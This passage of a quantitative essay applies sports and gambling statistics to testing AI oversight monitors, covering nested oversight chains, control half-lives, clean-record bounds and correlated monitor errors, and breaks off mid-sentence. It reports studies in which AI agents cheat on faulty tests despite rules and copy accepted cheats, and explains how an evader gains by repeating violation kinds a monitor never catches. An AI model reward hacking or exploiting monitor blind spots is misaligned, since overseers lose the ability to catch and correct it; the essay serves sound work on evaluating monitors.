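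A measure called efficiency compares scoring systems over many pairs of players. If the better player wins with probability θ, the system scores 2θ − 1 for that pair, and its efficiency is the average score over all pairs. Tossing a coin scores 0, and an oracle that always picks the better player scores 1. A best-of-five match has an efficiency of about 0.88 and a single set about 0.77, so the weaker player wins about 6% of matches and 11% of sets.

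The 6% figure is much lower than one in five because it is an average over pairs whose chances of winning a service point can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and many of those pairs are badly mismatched. For the 60–55 pair alone, the match's efficiency is only 0.59. A procedure for comparing monitors could perform just as well in a trial where most of the monitors were far apart in quality, and then do poorly on the two that an operator is choosing between.

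The rule for settling near-ties can greatly change a contest's length and efficiency. Peña and colleagues tried a best-of-45 series of tennis games in which, if the score reached 22 games each, play continued until one player led by two. This was slightly more efficient than a tennis match. But between two players who each win 90% of their service points, it would last 3,094 points on average, compared with 287 for a match, because such players almost never lose a game on serve. A single deciding game, with a coin toss for who serves, is quick, but whoever wins the toss often wins the contest. With that rule, the series had to be about 231 games long to be as efficient as a tennis match.

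### Playing until one side runs out

The number of points still to come isn't fixed at deuce, nor is the number of rounds in gambler's ruin, an old problem in probability. In gambler's ruin, each side starts with *a* units, the loser of each round gives the winner one unit, and play stops when one side has none left, so deuce is the case where *a* = 2.

The favourite's chance of winning follows from a short argument. Let *r* = *q*/*p*, where *p* is now the favourite's chance of winning a round and *q* the chance of losing it. When the favourite holds *k* units, look at the quantity *r*ᵏ. Its average after the next round is

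$$p\,r^{k+1}+q\,r^{k-1}=r^k(q+p)=r^k,$$

so on average it never changes. It starts at *rᵃ*. At the end it equals *r*²ᵃ if the favourite has won everything and 1 if the favourite has lost everything. If *P* is the favourite's chance of winning, then *rᵃ* = *P r*²ᵃ + (1 − *P*), and so

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^a}.$$

A player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins about 88% of contests in which each side starts with 50 units. The odds of winning the contest are the odds of winning one round raised to the power *a*, where *a* is the number of units each side starts with, so the rating gap is multiplied by *a*. The 51% player is about 7 rating points ahead in a single round and about 347 points ahead in this contest.

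This gambler's ruin contest takes about 1,900 rounds on average, while a majority series would need nearly 3,500 to be equally reliable. It is shorter because it stops as soon as one side is far enough ahead. The square-root law still applies, so if the edge is halved, both sides need twice the reserves for the same result, and the contest lasts four times as long.

Unequal reserves can outweigh a small edge. If the favourite starts with *a* units and the underdog with *b*, the favourite's chance of winning the contest is (1 − *rᵃ*)/(1 − *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ). A favourite that wins 51% of rounds but starts with 10 units against the underdog's 100 wins the contest only a third of the time, because the underdog can survive a much longer run of losses.

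Monitoring rarely works like this, because catching one evasion doesn't undo the harm from an earlier miss. Reserves might still matter to the people who run a monitor. A review team that loses a little of its managers' trust with each bad week could lose its funding during an unlucky run, even if its monitor is better than it needs to be.

### What leagues show

Professional sport provides real edges to put into these formulas. In *Randomness in Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012) counted upsets, defined as wins by the team with the worse record at the time, over decades of results in four North American leagues, including about 163,000 baseball games. In *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) instead estimated teams' strengths from about ten years of betting odds and simulated games between random pairs at a neutral venue.

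| League | Games won by the team with the worse record | Median chance that the better team wins a game | Games per team in a season | Chance that the best team finishes top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 44% | 56% | 162 | 31% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 41% | 57% | 80 | 32% |
| American football (NFL) | 37% | 64% | 16 | 30% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 37% | 67% | 80 | 45% |

The two methods broadly agree, although a team's record is a poor guide to its strength early in a season. *What is the most competitive sport?* found upsets in 45% of soccer games, which makes soccer slightly less predictable than any of the four. *Parity and Predictability of Competitions* found that adjusting for schedule difficulty changed the upset rates by less than one percentage point.

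The last column comes from simulations by Ben-Naim and colleagues. Even after 162 games, the best baseball team finishes top less than a third of the time. Going by the upset rates, the better team's edge is 6 percentage points in baseball and 9 in hockey. The square-root law implies that baseball needs 2.25 times as many games as hockey to give the best team the same chance of finishing top. It plays about twice as many, and the best team's chances in the two leagues are almost the same. Basketball has as long a season as hockey but a larger edge, so the best team comes first more often. American football fits the law less well, because it should need about 38 games to match hockey but does so with 16. Ties for first place, which are common after so few games, may explain some of the difference. The simulations also give the favourite the same chance in every game, however large the mismatch.

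Playoffs are much shorter than seasons. Given the median single-game chances that Lopez and colleagues estimated, the better team wins a best-of-seven series 63% of the time in baseball, 65% in hockey and 83% in basketball. A single football game identifies the better team about as reliably as a best-of-seven baseball series. When they simulated whole playoffs, football's single-game format was about as unpredictable as the existing formats in baseball and hockey.

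In simulations, every baseball playoff series would have to last about 75 games for the playoffs to be as predictable as basketball's. A rough calculation from the median chances of winning gives 63 games for baseball, 47 for hockey and 11 for football. The simulated figure for baseball is probably better because it includes home advantage and the full spread of team strengths.

Whether a sport counts as lucky therefore depends on whether one looks at single matches or whole seasons. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, estimated the role of luck in single matches and found it smallest in American football. An earlier ranking by Michael Mauboussin, based on whole seasons, had placed football among the luckier sports because its season is so short. Gilbert and Wells also point out that luck matters more when the players are close in skill, as they are at the top of any sport. Luck would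 also matter more in a comparison of the leading monitors if they were about equally good.

### Finding the best of many

Finding the best team in a league is harder than finding the better player in a two-player series because the gap between the best and second-best teams shrinks as teams are added. If *N* teams are evenly spaced in strength, the top two differ in win rate by an amount proportional to 1/*N*. By the square-root law, each team must then play a number of games proportional to *N*², so the whole league needs about *N*³ games, and doubling the number of teams multiplies the games by eight. Ben-Naim and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They also showed that in an ordinary league, where each pair meets twice, roughly the top √*N* teams have a realistic chance of finishing first, or about five teams in a league of 25.

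A knockout tournament among *N* teams needs only *N* − 1 games, but it is far less reliable than a league. With 16 teams, the winner must win four games in a row. If every game has a 40% chance of an upset, the best team wins the tournament 13% of the time and the worst team wins it 2.6% of the time. In a league, the worst team has almost no chance of winning.

Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a short preliminary round removes the weaker teams and the survivors play a long league. The number of games then grows only as *N* to the power 1.8, and even with ten teams, the number needed falls by a factor of more than ten. An operator with a dozen candidate monitors could likewise give them all a short test and save most of the labelled violations for the best three or four.

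### Where counting rounds suits monitoring

The majority rule is a natural way to choose between two monitors. Both monitors run at the same false-alarm rate on the same known violations. Only rounds in which one monitor catches the violation and the other misses it count, because a violation that both catch or both miss doesn't help show which is better.

Suppose the monitors have hit rates of 62% and 60%. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them catches the violation in about 48% of cases, and the better monitor is the one that catches it in 52.1% of those. To pick the better monitor 98% of the time, the operator needs about 2,270 such cases, or nearly 4,800 violations. Real monitors probably tend to miss many of the same violations. If these two disagreed on only 10% of violations, the better one would be right in 60% of the disagreements, and 100 disagreements, or about 1,000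 violations, would be enough. This reduction is a good reason to test both monitors on the same episodes.

Choosing the wrong monitor here would lead to 20 extra misses per 1,000 violations. A test is most likely to pick the wrong monitor when the difference between them is small, but that is also when a mistake does the least harm. If the operator can tolerate that many extra misses, they can stop testing well short of 98% and choose the cheaper monitor.

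The law also helps when a monitor has to meet a standard, though the required hit rate is then rarely 50%. If the required rate is 90% and the monitor's true rate is 92%, about 740 checked violations are enough for the measured rate to exceed the requirement 98% of the time. If 1.9% of episodes contain a violation, collecting that many would take about 39,000 episodes of ordinary use, so most operators would have to plant violations in a test.

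Winning the majority of rounds is a poor measure of harm. A monitor that catches 52% of violations will almost certainly catch more than it misses over 2,501 of them, but it will still miss about 1,200. More rounds make the monitor more certain to win the majority, but its catch rate stays at 52%. If each miss is an untidy edit, the total harm is what matters, and the operator can plan for it because the number of misses will usually fall within 50 of 1,200.

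A monitor that wins most rounds is still inadequate if one miss can leak a company's source code. A monitor that catches 90% of evasion attempts would win a best-of-seven series 99.7% of the time, but over seven attempts the evader would still have a 52% chance of getting at least one past it.

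## Contests settled by one failure or one catch

A monitor that catches 90% of attempts will probably miss at least one of seven, because it has to succeed every time and the chances of independent events multiply. In general, if each trial has a chance *p* of ending in a fatal miss, the chance of getting safely through *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Multiplication helps the monitor when a single catch is enough to stop the evader. If each attempt has a chance *d* of leading to a catch, the chance of at least one catch in *n* attempts is

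$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) contrasts two situations in computer security. In the defender's dilemma, the defender loses if an intruder breaks into any one machine, while in the intruder's dilemma, the intruder loses if the defender notices any one sign of the break-in. An intruder who leaves twenty independent traces, each with a 5% chance of attracting attention, has a 64% chance of being discovered. Discovery becomes more likely as a break-in spreads, because it leaves more traces. But the traces help only if the security team can see them, and Bejtlich points out that this often depends on other people, because the team doesn't own the computers.

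### Half-lives

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, so the chance of safety depends only on *np*, the average number of failures to expect. The half-life is the number of trials at which the chance of no failure has dropped to one half:

$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{0.69}{p}.$$

| Failure rate per trial | Half-life in trials | No failure in 100 trials | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
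|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When a single miss loses the contest, a monitor that catches 99.9% of violations lasts, on average, ten times as long as one that catches 99%. Under the majority rule, this difference hardly matters, because either monitor wins nearly every series.

The number of trials matters as much as the failure rate. Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard under which a nuclear reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. One reactor exactly at that limit has a 50% chance of core damage within about 6,900 years. In a fleet of 400 such reactors, there is a 50% chance that at least one suffers core damage within about 17 years.

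For a monitored agent, the failure rate per episode is the base rate of violations times the share that the monitor misses. Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a violation serious enough to be fatal, and the monitor misses 17% of such violations. The failure rate is then 0.0017%, and the half-life is about 41,000 episodes, which a company running 10,000 episodes a day would reach in about four days. Halving either the base rate or the miss rate would double the half-life, so it may be cheaper to make the agent better behaved than to improve the monitor.

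At a constant failure rate of 0.1% per episode, the half-life is 693 episodes, no matter how many safe episodes came before. After 693 safe episodes, the chance of getting through the next 693 is still one half.

### Failure rates that appear to fall

These calculations assume that *p* stays constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord made the same assumption about agents working on long tasks. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, an agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length.

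Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one extra parameter, which lets the risk of failure change during a task, and the fitted risk declined over the task for every model. With a typical value of that parameter, an agent succeeds 84% of the time on a task a tenth as long as its half-life, compared with 93% under a constant rate. If monitoring failures follow a similar curve, estimating risk from a half-life and a constant rate would understate the risk in the first episodes.

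But a falling curve doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same curve.

This could easily mislead an operator. Suppose half of a company's deployments have a failure rate of 2% per episode and the other half have a rate of 0.1%. The average rate starts at 1.05%. Among the deployments still running after 100 episodes, it is 0.34%, because most of the risky ones have failed and not because any deployment has become safer. About one in eight of the survivors still has the 2% rate, and an operator who thinks the monitors have improved with experience won't look for them.

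Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because runs of the same task agree more often when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A per-step failure rate measured in short tests may therefore be too low for long sessions.

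### A race between success and catch

So far, only one kind of event could end the contest. Now suppose that either a success or a catch ends it. Each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, and the monitor catches it with probability *c*. Otherwise the attempt has no effect, perhaps because the evader abandons it, and the contest continues.

Let *W* be the evader's chance of winning. The evader either wins on the first attempt or, if nothing comes of that attempt, is back where it started. So *W* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*W*, which gives

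$$W=\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

The dice game craps works this way. After a first roll of 4, the player keeps rolling until a 4 wins or a 7 loses. Of the 36 ways two dice can land, three make 4 and six make 7, so the player wins 3/9 of the time. The other 27 lead to another roll and don't change these odds.

If *s* is 52% and *c* is 48%, the first attempt decides the contest. If *s* is 0.52% and *c* is 0.48%, the contest lasts 100 attempts on average. The evader wins 52% of the time in both cases. A limit on the number of attempts leaves some contests undecided, but the evader still wins 52% of the rest. Under the majority rule, a side with a 52% chance of winning each round wins 98% of series of 2,501 rounds, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over that many rounds. That can't happen in a race, because the first decisive event ends it.

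A safeguard that makes half of all attempts end in neither a success nor a catch, regardless of whether the monitor would have caught them, halves both *s* and *c*. The contest then takes twice as many attempts, but the evader's chance of eventually winning stays the same. The delay may still help if the operator uses it to improve the monitor. To lower the evader's chance of winning, the operator has to reduce *s* by a larger factor than *c*, or raise *c*.

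### Harm that takes several successes

Some harms need more than one success. Leaking a password takes one, but biasing the results of a long research project might take dozens. If the evader needs *k* successes before the first catch, it has to win *k* decisive attempts in a row, and its chance of doing so is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+c}\right)^k.$$

| Evader's share of decisive attempts | 1 success needed | 5 needed | 10 needed | 50 needed | Average successes before the first catch |
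|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 4% | 0.14% | under 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 94% | 94% | 73% | 54% | 5% | 16 |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 99 |

Repetition now strongly favours the monitor, even though the evader is more likely to succeed on each attempt. The 94% row matches the audits described earlier, which had a 60% hit rate but covered only a tenth of episodes. Those audits stop a harm that takes one success only 6% of the time, but they stop a harm that takes 50 successes about 95% of the time.

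These results assume that the contest ends at the first catch. If the monitor only blocks the attempts it catches and the agent carries on, an evader that succeeds 52% of the time has a 99% chance of ten successes within 30 attempts. If the first catch stopped it, the chance would be 0.14%. Over 1,000 attempts, it would succeed about 520 times without the stopping rule and 1.1 times on average with it, even though the monitor is equally accurate in both cases. For harms that build up slowly, an operator may gain more from deciding in advance what happens after a catch than from a better monitor.

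The stopping rule can remove innocent models, because a false alarm looks like a catch until somebody checks it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an operator who withdrew each model at its first flag would lose half of all innocent models within about 14 episodes. If a careful review cleared all but one in a thousand of these false alarms, it would take nearly 14,000 episodes to lose half. Such a review might also wrongly clear some real catches. If it cleared a tenth of them, and those blocked attempts did no harm, the 52% evader's chance of reaching ten successes would rise from 0.14% to 0.24%. That seems a small increase in risk in exchange for keeping innocent models in use.

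Withdrawing a model may not end the contest either, if its replacement has the same tendencies. If each replacement starts from zero, the evader gets a new 0.14% chance with each one, which adds up to about 13% over 100 replacements. If the harm from earlier successes remains and the next model adds to it, a catch again changes nothing.

### Chains of oversight

Engels and colleagues applied the product rule to their chains of oversight, in which each model becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one once its own overseer has succeeded. They call this nested scalable oversight, and with *n* links its chance of success is

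$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}},$$

where *Gⱼ* is the rating of the Guard, or overseer, at link *j*, and *Hⱼ* is the rating of the Houdini that it oversees.

The operator can cover a given gap in ability with one long step or several short ones. Short steps make each link more reliable, but every extra link is another chance to fail. The simplest case is one in which each point of general ability adds one rating point in both roles. Let Δ be the ability gap between the first Guard and the last Houdini, and let *A* be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal ability. At every link, the Houdini is then rated Δ/*n* − *A* points above the Guard, so

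$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For a gap of 500 points, this gives the following chances of success.

| Guard's lead at equal ability | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 600 points | 64% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Extra links help only if the Guard has a lead at equal ability. Engels and colleagues proved that one link is best when the lead is zero, and their numerical results suggest the same when the Houdini leads. As the Guard's lead becomes very large, the best number of links approaches Δ ln 10/400, or one link for every 174 points of the gap Δ. The first few links bring most of the gain. With a 600-point lead, the second link adds 14 percentage points to the chance of success and the third adds one.

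They then put the fitted ratings from their four games into the product formula and chose the best number of links for each. At a gap of 400 points, the chance of success was 51.7% for Debate (barely better than guessing), 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from ability than Houdinis do, the best number of links rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two links were best only over a middle range of gaps, because the Houdini's rating climbs faster with ability and eventually overtakes the Guard's.

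A 400-point gap is wider than the range of ability Engels and colleagues tested. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and they caution that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the simplest product formula for a chain of AI agents assumes that the agents err independently, have the same error rate, and never correct an earlier agent's mistake. Models from one family often share biases, which undermines the independence assumption. If later agents can correct mistakes but the other assumptions hold, the formula gives an upper limit on the chain's failure rate.

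*Cognitive Cells* (2026), which studies groups of small language models, builds on John von Neumann's work on making reliable machines from unreliable parts. Checks that correct errors at intervals along a chain can keep its error rate bounded however long it gets, provided that each checker makes fewer errors than have built up since the last check. This may be harder in nested oversight than in ordinary computation, because a model that has escaped its overseer's control becomes the next overseer and may not try to correct anything.

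Another option is to put several judges on one link and let any of them raise the alarm. Three independent judges that each catch 60% of violations would together catch 94%, although a false-alarm rate of 5% each would become 14% for the group. Each judge needs to see the episode itself, because a judge that reads only an earlier judge's verdict can't find a violation that the verdict left out. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges never have more detailed information than earlier ones.

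### The control half-life

Even a reliable chain has to work repeatedly if developers keep building stronger models. Let *p* now be the chance that one complete exercise in nested oversight fails, and let τ be the time between exercises. If any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after time *t* is (1 − *p*) to the power *t*/τ. Engels and colleagues define the control half-life as the time at which this chance reaches one half:

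$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

A 1% risk taken every month gives a control half-life of 69 months, or less than six years, while the same risk taken once a year gives a half-life of 69 years. Developers can therefore extend the half-life by taking the risk less often or by making it smaller. At the success rates calculated for the four games, the half-life would be about one exercise for Debate and less than one for the others.

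Engels and colleagues call *p* the Compton constant. According to an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. If the risk per exercise were three in 100,000, the half-life would be about 23,000 exercises. Engels and colleagues' games provide no evidence that oversight of very strong models could bring the risk close to that level.

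### What a clean record proves

An operator usually doesn't know *p* and has to infer it from a record, which may contain no failures at all. A clean record can't show that *p* is zero, but it does make high values implausible. To find the largest value that is still reasonable at 95% confidence, set the chance of *n* clean trials equal to 5% and solve for *p*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general form, in which α is 5% for 95% confidence:

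$$(1-p_{\max})^n=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the 95% limit is close to 3/*n*. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 3%.

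Small samples prove very little. In an example from Carter and Woolson, seven patients take a cancer drug and a treatment meant to protect their hearing, and none loses any hearing. This shows with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%, roughly the rate expected without the treatment.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound to test whether an AI research agent needed its own experiments to reach a result. Fresh agents received the same starting information but no new measurements, and one success among them would have refuted the claim that the experiments were necessary. On each of two real datasets, none of 96 fresh agents succeeded. At 99% confidence, the chance that another would succeed is therefore at most 4.68%. At 95% confidence, 59 runs without a success would have been enough for a limit of about 5%.

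| Independent runs | Upper limit after no successes (99% confidence) | Chance of seeing a 1% event at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.2% | 26% |
| 96 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 192 | 2.4% | 85% |
| 384 | 1.2% | 98% |

An event with a true rate of 1% per run would be missed by 38% of audits of 96 runs. To show with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, an audit needs 44 runs without the event. It needs 90 to show the rate is below 5%, 228 for 2% and 459 for 1%.

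A clean record is also weak evidence that an equally long run of future episodes will be clean. After 1,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, the next 1,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the operator instead starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then after *n* clean episodes, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half.

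The limit also depends on how thoroughly the operator checked for violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thorough the detection was in any report of zero events, how many patients took part and for how long. If an audit catches only 60% of violations, 1,000 audited episodes without a flag put the base rate below 0.5% rather than 0.3%. Only violations count as trials when the operator estimates the monitor's miss rate, so if Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 dangerous actions in its test, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 5.6%.

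Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting with a probability distribution based on everything already known about the risk, then updating it with the record.

Suppose ten safeguards all have to work, and each has passed all 300 of its independent tests. The 95% upper limit on each safeguard's failure rate is about 1%, and the limit on the chance that at least one of the ten fails is also about 1%. Putting the ten separate limits into the product rule gives 9.5% instead, which is too high, because a clean record across all 3,000 tests would be practically impossible if the true chance were 9.5%. An operator who believed the 9.5% figure might replace the ten safeguards with a single one that fails 5% of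 the time.

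## Correlated episodes and opponents that change

A player who wins 52% of rounds wins about 90% of 1,001-round series, but only if the rounds are independent and the edge stays constant. Monitored episodes often meet neither condition. Their outcomes can be correlated because the same model and monitor are used in every episode, and hundreds of episodes may come from the same user or piece of software. The edge can also change because developers replace models and patch monitors during the contest.

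### The effective number of episodes

Let *r* be the correlation between the results of any two episodes. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two always match. If each result has variance σ², the total over *n* episodes has variance *n*σ² from the episodes themselves, plus *r*σ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

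$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With independent episodes, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The correlated episodes therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

When *r* is 0.01, which is close to no correlation, 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. By the square-root law, this reduces the 52% favourite's chance of winning the series from 90% to 65%. Adding more episodes can never raise the equivalent number above 1/*r*, or 100.

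| Episodes | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 52% favourite's best chance in a series | 90% | 66% | 55% |

What the episodes have in common limits how far a small advantage can grow. Suppose a monitor wins 52% of episodes on average, but its chance of winning varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Episodes against the same model then have a correlation of 0.05²/0.25, or 0.01. A very long series against one model shows only whether the monitor's chance against that model is above 50%, which is true for about 66% of models. More episodes improve the estimate for that model, but the operator has to test the monitor on more models to learn how it does against models in general.

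Correlation reduces the effective number of episodes much less if only nearby episodes share a cause. If episodes come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups, 1,000 episodes count as 526 independent ones and 10,000 count as 5,263. The effective number keeps growing without limit as episodes are added.

### Are points in tennis independent?

In tennis, the dependence between points seems to be mostly local. Klaassen and Magnus, cited by Newton and Aslam, analyzed 90,000 points at Wimbledon. They found that winning a point raised a player's chance of winning the next one and that servers did worse on important points, but these departures from independence were small. *Hot Racquet or Not?* (2020) found carry-over from as many as three previous points in Grand Slam matches, with a stronger effect for men than for women.

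If the correlation between consecutive points were 0.05 and faded over the next few, a match of 272 points would be equivalent to about 246 independent points. This is probably why formulas that assume independent points still predict matches well. There is also little sign that a player's underlying chance of winning a point changes from one match to the next. Pete Sampras's share of service points won had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across his seven matches at the 2002 US Open. If he served 130 points per match, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points.

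Some players may depart from independence more than others. *Are Top ATP Players Non-IID?* (2020) compared how many service games each of the top 50 men won with the number expected if points were independent. Three of the biggest servers, Opelka, Kyrgios and Isner, won more than expected, perhaps because they kept their best serves for the points that mattered most. In one match Pablo Carreño Busta won 17 percentage points more of his service games than expected, but a player serves only a dozen or so games in a match, so luck alone gives a standard deviation of around 12 percentage points.

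### Violations that cluster

AI agents that work together can be far more correlated than points in tennis. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade cheating on the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

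In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled each one as accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94% of agents who could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the record to test whether seeing them caused the difference. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, GPT-4.1 did so 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%.

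Luna's 44% cheating rate with no other cheating in view came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when that sentence was included, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when it was left out. A sentence that every agent reads can therefore raise the base rate of cheating for all of them before any agent has influenced another.

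Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

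Clustering on this scale leaves very little independent information. Suppose half of all teams could see an accepted cheat, and 94% of agents in those teams cheated, compared with 4% in the other teams. The correlation between two teammates would be about 0.81, and a team of 16 would give about as much information as 1.2 independent agents. An operator who checked 1,600 agents in 100 such teams could estimate the base rate about as precisely as by checking 122 unrelated agents.

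Cheats spread to other agents even after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

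The clusters did not persist when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because passing every test required cheating and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

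In real deployments, it is harder to tell whether agents influence one another or share the same inclination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents in which agents shared exploits on a message board, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Both influence and a shared inclination reduce the effective number of episodes, but separating the agents would help only if they were influencing one another.

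### Shared blind spots

Misses can cluster as well as violations. Suppose a monitor catches half of all attempts at 90% of the kinds of violation, and none at the other 10%. Its average hit rate is 45%. If attempts were independent, an evader making 20 of them would escape every time with probability 0.55 to the twentieth power, or about six in a million. But if the evader picks one kind at random and repeats it 20 times, it has a 10% chance of having picked a kind that the monitor never catches. The chance of detection is

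$$0.9\times(1-0.5^{20})\approx 90\%,$$

and further attempts can't raise it.

The effective number of episodes doesn't reveal this problem. The correlation between attempts of the same kind is 0.09 here, so 20 attempts count as about 7. Seven independent attempts at a 45% hit rate would still give a detection chance of nearly 99%. The effective number describes how much an average varies, which matters under the majority rule. Detection under the single-event rule depends on how often all the checks fail together, and the correlation between pairs doesn't determine that.

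*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the same point for groups of models. For example, suppose three monitors each miss half of all violations, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. If either all three miss or exactly one does, all three miss together 25% of the time. If either none miss or exactly two do, all three never miss together. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

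Chen measured joint failure among 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Choosing among the models' answers cannot produce a correct answer to those problems. Similarly, if every monitor passes a violation, no rule for combining their flags can catch it without also flagging innocent episodes that every monitor passes.

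An operator can look for blind spots by planting several violations of each kind. In the example, if the monitor misses five violations of one kind in a row, there is a 78% chance that it never catches that kind. Ten misses in a row raise the chance to 99%. Planting a hundred violations of a single kind would measure the monitor's hit rate for that kind precisely but give no information about the others.

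### Copies and varied monitors

Running the same model twice is the least effective way to fill a blind spot, because both copies have the same training and fail to recognise the same things. Their answers differ only through random variation. Closely related models are nearly as bad. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with an average of 60% across pairs of 71 models on that benchmark. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so blind spots may not shrink as fast as error rates.

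Models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula for effective numbers the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

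Whether variety helps depends on how accurate the monitors are as well as on how correlated they are. If two monitors miss violations at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same violation with probability

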